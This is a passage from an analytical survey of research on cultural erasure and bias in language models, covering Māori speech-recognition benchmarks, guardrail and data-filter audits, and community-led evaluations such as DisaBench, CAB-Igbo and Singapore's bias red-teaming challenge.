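The models removed expressions of politeness and social position most often, losing 71.5 per cent of them, compared with 37.1 per cent of distinctive vocabulary. Asking the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced the average loss by 29 per cent, though the improvement was sometimes superficial. Mistral, for example, might keep "kindly" in a sentence that no longer expressed deference. Qwen3-8B lost the fewest markers, but its rewrites were also the least faithful to the original meaning, so it may not be the best editor.

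The models were partly following the instruction. "Discuss about" is on the list of markers, and many people who ask for correct grammar would want the "about" removed. No speakers of the three varieties judged the results, and only 89 of the texts were Nigerian.

A clerk in Pune who writes to a client in Chicago may be glad when a language model replaces the Indian English in an email. If millions of clerks accept such edits, each may gain a little while Indian English slowly disappears from the emails and web pages that later readers and models learn it from. Such a decline would be a good example of a collective harm without an individual victim, but nobody has yet measured one.

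### Peoples on both sides of a border

The Hani of south-western China and the Akha of Thailand share a culture. A model can answer a direct question about this correctly but may deny the connection when asked to write about that culture. Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) found this in *Knowing Is Not Telling*, a study of nine peoples who live on both sides of China's border with mainland South-East Asia. They call the problem "identity ossification", meaning that a model ties a fluid, cross-border identity to a single state.

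For each people, they prepared a reference card from published research and had someone with community ties or regional expertise check it. They then asked GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, both from late 2025, 11 open questions in English and Chinese, such as "Describe the history of the Dai people." Separately, they asked a yes-or-no question about each matching fact. Another model scored the 396 open answers from 4 to 12, with higher scores for answers that described the cross-border ties and made the people, not a state, their subject. Nine volunteers, each a member of one of the peoples and trained in ethnology, scored 144 of these answers, and their scores agreed reasonably well with the model's.

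About a third of the answers (32.8 per cent) treated the people as belonging to only one state. The rate was 10.1 per cent for GPT-5.1 in English and 62.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 in Chinese. One of DeepSeek's answers described the Wa at length as a Chinese minority without mentioning the Wa State in Myanmar. When asked whether someone could be both Chinese Jingpo and Wunpawng, DeepSeek wrote about the equality of China's ethnic groups under the Communist Party instead of answering.

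Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main cause. Open answers scored 8.50 on average when the model got the fact right in the yes-or-no question and 8.35 when it got the fact wrong, a difference well within chance. Gemini-3.1-Pro, Qwen3.6-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no significant difference either. However, the two main models gave the same yes-or-no answer on all three attempts for only 83.6 per cent of the questions, and this inconsistency could hide a modest effect of knowledge.

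Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the field has no systematic way to measure which cultures models erase or distort. They consider Global MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, a step towards one. But a model could score perfectly on any benchmark of factual questions about culture and still give an account centred on one nation whenever it chooses what to include.

Sun and colleagues' test also meets most of Liu and colleagues' requirements. It targets a named people, and the reference card sets out the base knowledge and much of the alternative. One weakness is that China officially recognises all nine peoples as national minorities, so a model writing in Chinese can fall back on that ready-made category. The results may not apply to the Kurds or the Sámi.

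### Filters that remove text before training

Tests of outputs cannot show at what stage a group went missing. Before training, developers usually filter hateful or sexual material out of web text. Some also add guardrails, separate models that block unsafe questions and answers once a chatbot is in use. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters and three guardrails on sentences from English web pages.

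The filters, which date from 2017 to 2024, were two lists of banned words (Hatebase for slurs and Shutterstock for sexual terms) and two classifiers (HateBERT and one from the Dolma training corpus). The guardrails, released in 2024 and 2025, were Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which came from an academic project.

Shutterstock flagged 99.3 per cent of the sentences that mentioned Central Americans, and Llama-Guard flagged 95.9 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for other regions and 6.5 per cent for Western Europe. Shutterstock and all three guardrails also flagged sentences about women or transgender people more often than those about men or cisgender people.

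Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only for the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they don't show that filters delete nearly everything written about Central America. Suppose 10,000 sentences mention Hondurans, the filters together flag 100 of them, and Shutterstock flags 99 of those. Shutterstock's rate in the audit would be 99 per cent, even though it removed only about 1 per cent of the mentions. Measuring what share of a group's mentions the filters remove requires counting all the mentions, including those that no filter flagged.

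It is also possible that many of the Central American sentences were pornographic spam, which would explain why a list of sexual words and three separate guardrails agreed so closely. In that case, removing them might benefit Central Americans.

Two linguistics students who read 500 sentences thought that the filters and guardrails removed far too much. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3 per cent of those the guardrails flagged. One flagged sentence was about the poor reception of a Black woman who sang frankly about sex in the early 1970s. These percentages don't apply to filtered text in general, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students also disagreed on 15 per cent of the sentences.

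The audit suggests that filtering training text could erase a people from a model's outputs. This is plausible because Schwöbel and colleagues found that models mention countries about as often as their training text does. No one has tested this directly by training one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then comparing what they write about Hondurans.

### Whether a city can stand for a culture

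Cities and countries are convenient units. Qadri and colleagues chose cities because a standard list of them is easy to make, whereas governments record ethnicity in different ways or not at all. But a city is a poor proxy for a people. If PaLM 2 had recommended Auckland and Phoenix, its output would have included two missing cities but still told readers nothing about Māori or the Havasupai.

"Western Africa" is an even weaker example of a group with shared interests. It is a statistical category, and most of the people in it would sooner call themselves Yoruba, Wolof or Ghanaian. In this respect, they are more like people an analyst has grouped because they are near the same phone antenna than like a tribe. Each of them may have a complaint about the travel advice, but it is hard to name an interest they share as West Africans that the advice harms.

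Sun and colleagues trace the preference for countries to "methodological nationalism", the habit of treating the nation-state as the natural unit of social life. A test of how well a model represents China and Myanmar can give high scores for both and still overlook the Wa, whose complaint is that the model splits them between the two countries. Their study shows that researchers can test how models represent peoples directly, but it needed nine reference cards and nine qualified volunteers. Doing the same for a thousand peoples would be a very large project.

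Testing whether a model mentions particular cities and countries can still help detect cultural erasure. A model that never mentions Nigeria is unlikely to represent the Yoruba well, so a bad score suggests erasure, though a good score doesn't rule it out.

### Whether equal shares are the right goal

Even with better units, equal shares would be a strange aim for travel advice. Someone who likes museums wants good museums, and some places have more of them than others. Some communities would also rather not appear. A people that restricts who may attend a ceremony has no reason to want a chatbot to recommend it to everyone who asks for a spiritual journey. A model could also meet a quota for African cities by recommending them all as "authentic places", which would simplify them instead of omitting them. Qadri and colleagues accept that statistical parity isn't enough, because how a model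 represents a culture matters as well as how often.

Qadri and colleagues treat a lack of culture and a surplus of economics in descriptions of African cities as an example of the "single story" about a people that the writer Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie warned against. But a trader in Lagos might be proud that a model calls the city a commercial centre. Adichie's objection is to telling only one story, so a better measure might count how many different themes a model uses for each city.

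Liu and colleagues discuss a case from the philosopher Warmhold Mollema that shows how hard it can be to decide what answer is fair. When asked what gives life to the body, ChatGPT draws on Western biology and Christianity and doesn't mention *okra* or *sunsum*, concepts in the philosophy of the Akan of West Africa. Mollema doesn't think ChatGPT should give Akan answers by default. Listing every people's view would make the answer unreadable, and choosing one at random would make it useless to most people who asked.

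Some results can still be wrong. Reasonable people can disagree about whether West Africa should appear in 3 or 30 of 280 answers and still agree that London shouldn't be the only Northern European city named.

### From a pattern in outputs to an effect on a community

None of these studies measured the effects of model outputs on people. Qadri and colleagues note that online travel is a $475 billion industry, which shows how much money is at stake but not that Dakar lost any of it. That would require travellers to follow a chatbot's advice to visit Paris when they would otherwise have gone to Dakar, and most people who ask where to see art probably wouldn't have gone to West Africa anyway.

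Researchers could test some of this by randomly giving travellers lists with or without Dakar and seeing where they book. They could also have students read a model's descriptions of African cities and compare the students' beliefs before and afterwards. Liu and colleagues explicitly allow for such work, since the object of analysis in their definition can be a system's effect on its users as well as its output.

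In employment, the link to a tangible loss is more direct. *Web search in Latin America* describes earlier research in which models recommended jobs to people of 20 nationalities, and Mexicans received the suggestions with the lowest median salary. A job seeker who follows such advice loses income. But this is an aggregated harm, made up of many separate losses, and discrimination law already has ways of dealing with it.

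Another reply is that a representational harm needs no further effect to count as a harm. If a newspaper spent 50 years describing a people only as poor, those people could fairly object without showing that anyone had lost a job. This seems right, but it requires a different kind of evidence, which shows that the portrayal wrongs the people portrayed. They are in a better position to say whether it does than a Google researcher or a labeller.

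## Te Hiku Media's benchmark for Māori speech

Language experts at Te Hiku Media examined the test that most companies use to score speech recognisers, decided that its Māori was bad, and built their own. They scored their speech recogniser on both tests as they developed it. It improved on their own test, which used recordings of elders, but got worse on the companies' test.

### Word error rate

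Both tests use word error rate, for which *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) gives the standard formula:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I count the wrong, missing and added words (substitutions, deletions and insertions), and N is the number of words in a reference transcript, which is supposed to be correct. If someone says "the boat left the harbour at dawn" and the program writes "the boats left harbour at the dawn", it has got one word wrong, dropped one and added one, so its word error rate is 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

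The formula gives every error the same weight, which became a problem when Te Hiku retrained its program to stop it losing a second speaker's words. Leoni and colleagues report that the new version had a lower word error rate but had begun to misspell northern speech. Native speakers in the far north often pronounce "wh" as "h", so that *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like *hakarongo*. Earlier versions had spelt such words correctly, but the new one sometimes turned *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which makes no sense. The language experts refused to release it until the engineers had fixed this. They accepted another new error, a confusion of the tense markers *ko* and *kua*, because the sentence was grammatical either way.

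An average error rate can also hide failures in the less-used language of a mixed recording. Wong, Wong She and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research*, tested OpenAI's Whisper on a ten-minute interview with a Chinese New Zealander who switched between English, Cantonese, Taishanese and te reo Māori. The best version had a word error rate of 12.1 per cent, but Whisper transcribed the Chinese speech poorly. When set to English, two versions transcribed a Cantonese phrase meaning "go to hell" as "New Zealand".

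### Wikipedia sentences in translation

The companies' test is FLEURS, which covers 102 languages. Its developers, at Google and Meta, started with 2,009 sentences from English Wikipedia that professional translators had already put into the other languages. They aimed to record three native speakers reading each sentence, and other workers discarded recordings that didn't match the text (Conneau, Ma and colleagues, *FLEURS*, 2022). Using the same sentences in every language lets developers compare results, and adding a language takes only a translator and some readers. Companies still advertise their FLEURS scores. Microsoft AI announced in *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (September 2026) that its model ranked first across 60 languages, with an average word error rate of 5.2 per cent.

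Conneau and colleagues describe their transcripts as high quality, but Duncan and colleagues, all from Te Hiku, assessed the Māori portion as they would a student's work and called it "extremely poor". The translations contain mistakes typical of beginners and intermediate learners, who tend to follow English grammar. The translator described heavy traffic as *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight. Many words have misplaced macrons, the bars that mark long vowels. The text mentions Māori people only four times, always about their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago.

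Only four people seem to have read the sentences aloud, and two of them pronounce te reo poorly. Some also misread the text. In one sentence, the reader says *haehae* ("slash") instead of *hiahia* ("want"), and makes four more mistakes in the first 15 words. A program that transcribed this reader exactly would have a word error rate of 33 per cent on those words.

A program can also lose points for correct spelling. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) sets out OpenAI's scoring rules, which strip accents from English text but leave macrons in Māori. A program that correctly writes *tōna* is therefore marked wrong wherever the translator wrote *tōnā*.

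### What Te Hiku put in Te Taumata

Te Hiku's own benchmark, Te Taumata, contains about 10.5 hours of speech, mostly interviews and conversation. Duncan and colleagues compare it with the Māori part of FLEURS:

| | Te Taumata | FLEURS in Māori |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Distinct sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Words | 89,277 | 30,794 |
| Distinct words | 6,402 | 2,033 |
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |

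Te Taumata has four times as many sentences but almost eleven times as many distinct ones, because FLEURS repeats sentences in different voices. (Duncan and colleagues presumably counted only the part of FLEURS reserved for testing, since the full set has more than 421.)

Te Hiku divided the benchmark into smaller ones for different kinds of speech:

- Native Sound has four speakers born before 1930. Some were active in education, broadcasting or politics, while others spoke te reo more informally, mainly at home.
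- The contemporary sets cover people who learnt te reo as children, often in Māori-language preschools and schools, and people who learnt it later in life.
- The bilingual sets have 13 people who switch between Māori and English, many of them recorded at community meetings.
- The New Zealand English set has eight people with "true Kiwi accents", which recognisers trained on other kinds of English may handle badly.

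One person transcribed each recording and a senior language expert reviewed the transcript. They kept one-word replies such as *āe* ("yes"), and they didn't treat every pause as the end of a sentence, because the elders speak slowly.

### Why the elders' speech came first

Duncan and colleagues expect contemporary speakers to be the main users of speech technology, but they prioritised the Native Sound set, whose speakers learnt te reo largely without the influence of English at home. Because the language then declined rapidly in the first half of the twentieth century, far fewer people grew up hearing such speech. Te Hiku wants today's learners to aspire to speak this way, and has broadcast interviews with elders since the 1990s partly for that reason.

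A speech recogniser can caption and transcribe the archive so that learners can find an elder talking about a subject that interests them, though it doesn't itself teach pronunciation. It is no longer possible to record many more speakers born before 1930, since they would now be at least 96.

As the program got better at Native Sound, it got slightly worse at bilingual speech and at the speech of contemporary speakers who had learnt te reo as children. Duncan and colleagues consider this acceptable because the elders' speech matters most to the language community. They don't describe how they consulted younger speakers, who might have chosen differently if, for example, they wanted captions for their videos.

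### Better on elders, worse on FLEURS

Te Hiku used its own test sentences to measure the fall in word error rate from 27 to 10 per cent. Ten per cent is a good score for conversation. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), the best current systems get around 2 per cent on read speech and 5 to 12 per cent on spontaneous speech, although comparisons between different tests are rough. The fall doesn't show how much careful data selection contributed, because Te Hiku also changed the program's architecture and increased its training data from about 400 hours to 5,000.

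Duncan and colleagues also ran two versions of Whisper and Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech model on Te Taumata. Whisper has 1,550 million parameters and Meta's model has 1,000 million, compared with 120 million for Te Hiku's. The results are useful for a community choosing a tool for its own archive, but the test favors Te Hiku's program. Much of that program's training data comes from the same archive as the test, and Duncan and colleagues don't say whether any speakers appear in both. The reference transcripts also follow Te Hiku's conventions. If they write numbers as numerals, as Te Hiku's project does, a model that correctly spells out a number would be marked wrong.

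As Te Hiku's own program improved on Native Sound, it got worse on FLEURS. A developer who used FLEURS to choose between versions would have kept an older one that was worse at recognizing elders' speech.

Duncan and colleagues suggest that the FLEURS score got worse because the benchmark lacks native speech, and they treat the result as further evidence that FLEURS is unfit for their purpose. The lack of native speech explains why getting better at elders' speech wouldn't improve the score, but not why the score got worse.

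### Other explanations for the decline

The most likely explanation is that the program became more specialised. It also got worse at transcribing some of Te Hiku's own contemporary and bilingual recordings, so the faults in FLEURS can't be the only cause. A program that has adapted to slow conversation about life in the far north may lose some of its ability to transcribe long, formal sentences full of foreign place names.

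English training data may have contributed. At one stage Te Hiku added 930 hours of English, and its team suspected that this had caused the *haka mua* problem by strengthening the link between the sound "h" and the letter "h". They fixed it by adding about 90 hours of regionally varied Māori and more than 500 hours of synthetic bilingual speech. A program trained on more English might also write foreign names the English way where the FLEURS translator used a Māori form, but this is a guess.

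The explanation for the rising error rate most favourable to Te Hiku is that the FLEURS transcripts contain errors. A program that learns to put macrons in the right places loses any points it used to gain by making the same mistakes as the translator. Misread sentences explain a high error rate more easily than a rising one, because they were in the test all along.

The result could also be due to chance. Native Sound and FLEURS each have only four speakers, so a change that affects one voice can noticeably shift the average. The published charts include just two versions of Te Hiku's program and have no error bars. In the conference's checklist, Duncan and colleagues say the paper has no experiments that call for error bars, which is hard to accept because its main result is a comparison of scores.

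Te Hiku could settle much of this with fairly little effort. FLEURS is public, so Te Hiku's experts could correct the Māori transcripts and score the old and new versions of the model again. If the new version still did worse, they could ask fluent contemporary speakers to read the corrected sentences aloud. A decline that remained after both changes would be a real loss of ability with formal te reo, which matters to anyone transcribing news bulletins.

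### Māori scores in 2026

Recent models do much better on FLEURS in Māori. The best version of Whisper in 2022 had a word error rate of 38.5 per cent. *FireRedAudio* (2026) reports 17.8 per cent for the general-purpose audio model it introduces, 26.9 per cent for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and 33.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is unclear whether these models also understand elders better, since Te Hiku's experience shows that a model can improve at one task while getting worse at the other.

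Advertising makes the scores harder to interpret. ElevenLabs' *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription* promotes the company's tool with a word error rate of "just 3.1%" on FLEURS, but doesn't make clear which language the figure is for. A customer would assume Māori, but that would be less than a fifth of FireRedAudio's rate. Te Hiku's publicity is also imprecise. Scoop gave a single accuracy rate of 92 per cent for tools that transcribe speech, assess pronunciation and read text aloud, which are three different tasks. *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, Lee's post on the chipmaker Nvidia's blog, more sensibly applies the figure to transcription alone.

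### A benchmark that outsiders cannot run

Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that Te Taumata favours the Māori of the far north, and they plan to add other dialects. Until they do, an iwi elsewhere can't assume that a 10 per cent error rate applies to its speakers. Duncan and colleagues also acknowledge that men are overrepresented in the bilingual and English recordings. Ten of the 13 bilingual speakers are men, partly because men do most of the talking at the gatherings where Te Hiku found people switching languages naturally.

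Outsiders can't measure how much these imbalances matter, because Te Hiku keeps the benchmark private to protect the language community's sovereignty over its data. The elders in the recordings talk about their upbringing, going to war, and forgotten plants that people once used for pain. Te Hiku has good reason to keep the recordings private, because publishing them would let web crawlers collect the kind of plant knowledge that the elder in the earlier example shared on the radio, along with the voices of people who may no longer be alive to object.

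Keeping the benchmark private also protects its validity as a test. Developers can train on a public benchmark, deliberately or by accident, and a good score may then reflect memorization rather than skill. FLEURS includes a training set, so developers can legitimately prepare a model for its style of sentence.

The strongest argument against secrecy is that outsiders cannot check Te Taumata for mistakes. Te Hiku's experts could expose the wrong macrons and misread sentences in FLEURS only because Google and Meta had published the data. Te Hiku's transcribers are surely more careful, but every collection of nearly 90,000 words contains mistakes, and mistakes that match the program's own errors would make it seem more accurate than it is.

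Keeping the recordings secret also limits which models Te Hiku can test. It can run a downloaded copy of Whisper on its own computers, but to test a model that runs only on a company's servers, it would have to send the company the recordings. This may be why Duncan and colleagues tested OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper on FLEURS but not on Te Taumata. Many of the strongest models are now available only through company servers, so Te Hiku may have to choose between comparing its program with them and keeping the elders' recordings private.

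*BlasBench* (Raj and Conway, 2026), an open alternative for Irish, tested 12 systems using published scoring software that accounts for Irish accent marks and the changes Irish makes to the beginnings of words. Every version of Whisper had a word error rate above 100 per cent, and anyone can check that result. But the recordings come from FLEURS and from Common Voice, a public collection, so Raj and Conway had no private archive to protect. Their method corrects how a program's output is scored but leaves the recorded speech unchanged, so it would not have made the Māori part of FLEURS any more relevant to Māori life.

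Partial checks are possible without publishing the recordings. Duncan and colleagues say that others working on Māori speech contact them to share tools and benchmarks. The University of Auckland's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test* (2024) describes the work of the university's Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound with Te Hiku on transcription, which should show how well the program transcribes recordings from outside Te Hiku's archive. An earlier collaboration, Watson, Allen and colleagues' *Towards Automatic Marking of Pepeha* (2023), compared a Māori pronunciation tool's scores with those of trained human markers on short formal speeches by 304 people. Two of the five researchers work for Te Hiku, so this was not an independent check.

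Collaboration depends on Te Hiku's goodwill, and Te Hiku may not invite critics. A better arrangement would let any developer submit a model for Te Hiku to run on its own machines, while language experts from another iwi check a random sample of the transcripts and publish what they find. The recordings would stay in Kaitāia, and Te Hiku would no longer be the only judge of its own program. Some models would remain untested because their developers refuse to hand them over, but that would be due to the developers' secrecy rather than Te Hiku's.

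## Audits designed and judged by the communities concerned

Te Hiku could build its own test because it had an archive, engineers and language experts. Most communities that want to check a language model have none of these, but they have members who can tell when an answer is wrong. An audit involves asking a model many questions and looking for harmful patterns in its answers. Companies and academics usually run these audits, but some researchers have begun handing parts of the work to the people the answers affect.

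### Twenty-two teachers on Oʻahu

In March 2025, Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four one-hour workshops with 22 public elementary school teachers on the Hawaiian island of Oʻahu (*Whose Knowledge Counts?*, 2026). One of the two host schools has a programme taught entirely in ʻŌlelo Hawaiʻi, the Hawaiian language. Public schools in Hawaiʻi must teach Hawaiian language and culture, so a model's mistakes can easily end up in a lesson. Fifteen of the teachers already used AI in their teaching, and half the group had personally come across biased output.

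The researchers showed the teachers real outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini. One was a maths puzzle for ten-year-olds in Honolulu about three children picking pineapples. Many of the teachers found it offensive because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawaiʻi, and one said that pineapples "don't represent us at all". They would have preferred *kalo* (taro). The puzzle also has no whole-number answer, since one child would have picked 4.8 pineapples. Anyone who does the sum can find that error, but an auditor unfamiliar with Hawaiʻi would probably have thought the pineapples were a harmless local detail.

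The teachers had noticed other faults that an outsider would probably miss. ChatGPT mixed up two traditional stories about the demigod Māui, about finding the islands and catching the sun. Its account of history favoured the American government's side and left out Queen Liliʻuokalani's. A picture of a "modern classroom" looked to them like the 1980s, and a request for a picture of *hukilau*, a fishing method, first produced an old-fashioned line drawing, as if Hawaiian culture belonged to the past.

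Every child in the classroom picture also looked Polynesian, but one teacher guessed that about 30 per cent of the school's pupils were white. A test for erasure that counted how often Hawaiians appear would have given this picture a high score.

### Tracing a teacher's teachers

One of the three kinds of tool the teachers sketched would put a bright warning on doubtful output and let pupils add their own reports. Another would show whose perspectives an answer included and whose were missing. Zhao and colleagues warn that such a tool could present a false colonial account as just one more perspective.

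The most distinctive design would trace an answer to its source, then show the source's author and the author's teacher. Ordinary citations would not be enough, because a Hawaiian proverb can have several legitimate interpretations. A teacher in the immersion programme explained that people decide whether to trust an interpretation by asking who the interpreter's *kumu* (teacher) was.

Zhao and colleagues used these ideas to design a browser extension with a shared database of reports, but have no results from its use. The teachers wanted to decide whether a lesson plan was suitable, or whether to use AI at all, and rarely expressed interest in improving the companies' models. For them, an audit could therefore succeed by leading a school to stop using a chatbot.

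The source-tracing tool would need a collection of material that Hawaiians trust and a record of who taught whom. Teachers in the immersion programme were already afraid to put their own materials online, mentioning people on the internet who "use Hawaiian culture against us". A company could also copy the collection and train its next model on it without giving anything back, and the audit would then have supplied the knowledge that the model lacked. Zhao and colleagues therefore want the database to stay on local computers and be open only to a trusted community.

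The teachers disagreed about who should run it. One workshop favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third leaned towards letting each school decide. The researchers had planned a general tool for all of Hawaiʻi but abandoned the idea after the workshops.

The teachers in the study volunteered, so those most opposed to AI probably stayed away. No pupils or cultural practitioners took part. Two of the nine researchers are Native Hawaiian, but the three who analysed the discussions were all cultural outsiders.

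### DisaBench and disabled people as a community

A community that audits a model can be defined by disability rather than by ancestry, language or territory. In *DisaBench*, three Microsoft researchers worked with disabled people to build a benchmark of harms to disabled people (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026). More than 100 disabled people attended five workshops to help identify the harms, and disabled contributors could veto any category they did not find meaningful. The final list has twelve categories, including physical harm, stereotyping, pity, erasure and "digital strain", which covers answers too long or confusing for some users to process.

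DisaBench has 175 prompts, 81 of which are ordinary questions rather than attempts to provoke a model. For example, a blind person might ask how to fry an egg, and a model might suggest touching the hot pan. The benchmark covers harm to one person, such as a burn from the pan, as well as harm to a group, such as an answer that describes blind people as pitiable and affects how others see all of them.

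Kim and colleagues gave the prompts to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, which produced 525 responses. Four annotators with experience of disability rated every prompt, but only two of them judged each response. They disagreed on 143 responses, or 27.2 per cent.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. In DisaBench, pₒ was 72.8 per cent. If each rater called about 26 per cent of the responses harmful, they would agree by chance on about 61 per cent, so kappa would be about 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.31, but only 0.09 for pity. They attribute the low figure for pity to real disagreement among disabled people about what counts as pity. That is plausible, but the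 category has only 11 prompts, so the figure is not very reliable.

A fifth person settled the disputes. This person had expertise in red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, but no lived experience of disability. The overall harm rate was 23.6 per cent. It would have been 12.8 per cent if every disputed response had counted as safe and 40 per cent if every one had counted as harmful, so the choice of adjudicator mattered a great deal. Kim and colleagues concede that this adjudicator noticed fewer subtle harms than annotators with relevant experience.

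### Multiple-choice questions about Igbo culture

About 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak Igbo. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAB-Igbo, a benchmark of 296 questions on family, festivals and religion, food, funerals, proverbs, and social customs. One question asks how a family interprets a kola nut that splits into exactly five parts. Native speakers checked every question, and the researchers changed or dropped any that the speakers could not agree on.

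Each question comes in English and Igbo, and in two formats, so that a model either picks one of four answers or explains the matter in a few sentences. On a sample of 59 questions, GPT-4o mini picked the right answer 87.0 per cent of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 97.2 per cent for picking answers and 26.0 per cent for explanations. None of the other six models scored above 4.5 per cent for explanations.

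Most of the eight models wrote well. GPT-4o mini and three others scored between 1.74 and 2 out of 2 for language quality, but about 0.1 or less for cultural accuracy. These averages include English answers, so they somewhat overstate how well the models write Igbo. For most of the models, accuracy was about as low in English as in Igbo, which suggests that they lacked the cultural knowledge, not just the Igbo to express it. None of the eight is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap between language quality and cultural accuracy may have narrowed since.

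A single linguist, a native speaker, scored all 1,415 explanations and gave each one the same mark for accuracy as for richness of detail. Uzor and colleagues reasonably argue that an inaccurate answer can't be rich, but an accurate answer can still lack detail, so the linguist probably recorded one judgement on both scales. With only one judge, we can't tell whether the 2.3 per cent figure reflects gaps in the model's knowledge or strict marking, although strictness alone probably wouldn't explain such a large gap.

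### Nine countries in Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a larger exercise in late 2024 with the non-profit Humane Intelligence. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online. Each country's experts first chose the biases that worried them most. India's experts added caste to the list, and South Korea's added physical appearance.

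The participants tested four models, including Claude 3.5 and a version of Llama 3, while posing as ordinary users. One participant asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model named them Kok Wei, Siva and Razif. Singaporeans would recognise the local stereotypes of a Chinese gambler, an Indian drunk and a Malay drug user, but a foreign reader might not.

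At the in-person event, participants flagged 2,209 answers, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them as biased. Participants needed only one prompt to produce 86.1 per cent of these, which IMDA treats as evidence that bias is easy to elicit. But the scoring system gave three points for a success with one prompt and one point for a success with three, so participants had an incentive to use fewer prompts.

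Regional languages accounted for 69.4 per cent of the accepted answers. Annotators accepted 67.2 per cent of the flagged answers in those languages, compared with 49.2 per cent in English. IMDA suggests that safeguards may be weaker outside English but cautions that the participants' language skills also influenced the result. The choice of judges may have influenced it too, because annotators from each country scored the regional-language answers and IMDA-affiliated staff scored the English ones. The percentages cover only flagged answers, so they don't measure how often the models are biased.

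The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) calls Singapore a "bright spot" for this kind of work. However, Singapore's next red teaming challenge focused on leaks of private data (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026), so it did not measure whether cultural bias had declined.

### When other models do the judging

IMDA found human judging so expensive that it is looking for ways to automate it. *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) used automatic judging to measure how extra training changed the share of culturally harmful answers from a small Mistral model. The share fell from 71.96 to 2.35 per cent on 348 questions written about particular cultures, and from 17.69 to 3.07 per cent on 814 general questions with the name of a culture added. The paper also reports a fall from 71.96 to 3.07 per cent, which combines the first test's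 starting rate with the second test's final rate.

The researchers used preference tuning. They gave the model pairs of answers to the same question and adjusted its parameters to make the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. In many of the pairs, a Llama model wrote the preferred answer and Mistral wrote a deliberately harmful one.

GPT-4 and Llama Guard 2, a safety filter, judged the results, and four AI safety experts decided the cases where the two models disagreed. GPT-4 was told to answer "Not-Harmful" if unsure. Seven students for each culture had checked the questions, but they did not grade the model's answers. Human evaluators also checked a fifth of the test data for qualities such as empathy, but Banerjee and colleagues do not say whether these evaluators belonged to the cultures concerned.

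The model was trained on data that both of its automatic judges had helped prepare. Llama Guard had confirmed which answers were safe or harmful, and GPT-4 had chosen the better of two safe answers.

The fall is still too large to dismiss. The same judges scored the model before and after training, and the model hardly became more likely to refuse harmless questions. The training evidently taught it not to go along with insulting questions, such as how "Arab xenophobia" holds Arabs back. But a polite, empty answer would also pass this test, and nobody asked a representative group of Arabs what they thought of the new answers.

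Other results give good reason to check automatic judges against people. When Kim and colleagues ran two automatic classifiers on the DisaBench responses, the classifiers caught only 1 and 2 per cent of those that people had labelled harmful. Uzor and colleagues had Gemini grade explanations that their linguist had also graded. The two gave identical marks for language quality in 90.9 per cent of cases, but agreed poorly on cultural accuracy, where Gemini's marks were too high. Banerjee's group could have had members of each culture grade a random sample of answers without knowing which came from the retrained model. Where the members and the automatic judges agreed, the group could reasonably have let the judges grade the rest.

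### Choosing judges when a community disagrees

Belonging to a community does not make someone a good judge of everything about it. Some teachers on Oʻahu saw nothing wrong with the pineapples. When the researchers showed participants in one workshop a faulty picture of an *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, they had never heard of the object. In a school where most staff had recently moved from the mainland, a majority vote might approve both the pineapples and the faulty picture.

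Zhao and colleagues suggest giving newcomers simpler tasks and leaving interpretation to people who have earned more trust. This fits the Hawaiian practice of asking who someone's teacher was. But whoever decides whom to trust also has a lot of control over the findings. The council that objected to the elder's broadcast in the earlier example might well leave her off the panel.

Recruitment also affects whose views an audit includes. Kim and colleagues found their workshop participants through a network of disabled employees, which presumably left out most disabled people without jobs. Their annotators tended to rate the categories close to their own experience as most harmful, so a panel with different disabilities might have ranked the harms differently.

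Dropping disputed questions, as Uzor and colleagues sometimes did, makes a benchmark easier to score. It also tends to remove customs that differ between villages or generations, which makes the culture look more uniform than it is. Publishing the disagreement would often be better. If two blind judges found an answer demeaning and two judges with other disabilities did not, a developer can learn more from that disagreement than from a single verdict of "safe".

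Collecting more answers doesn't make up for having too few judges. A thousand more explanations marked by the same linguist would give a more precise estimate of that linguist's opinion, but would not show whether other Igbo speakers share it.

### The cost of judging

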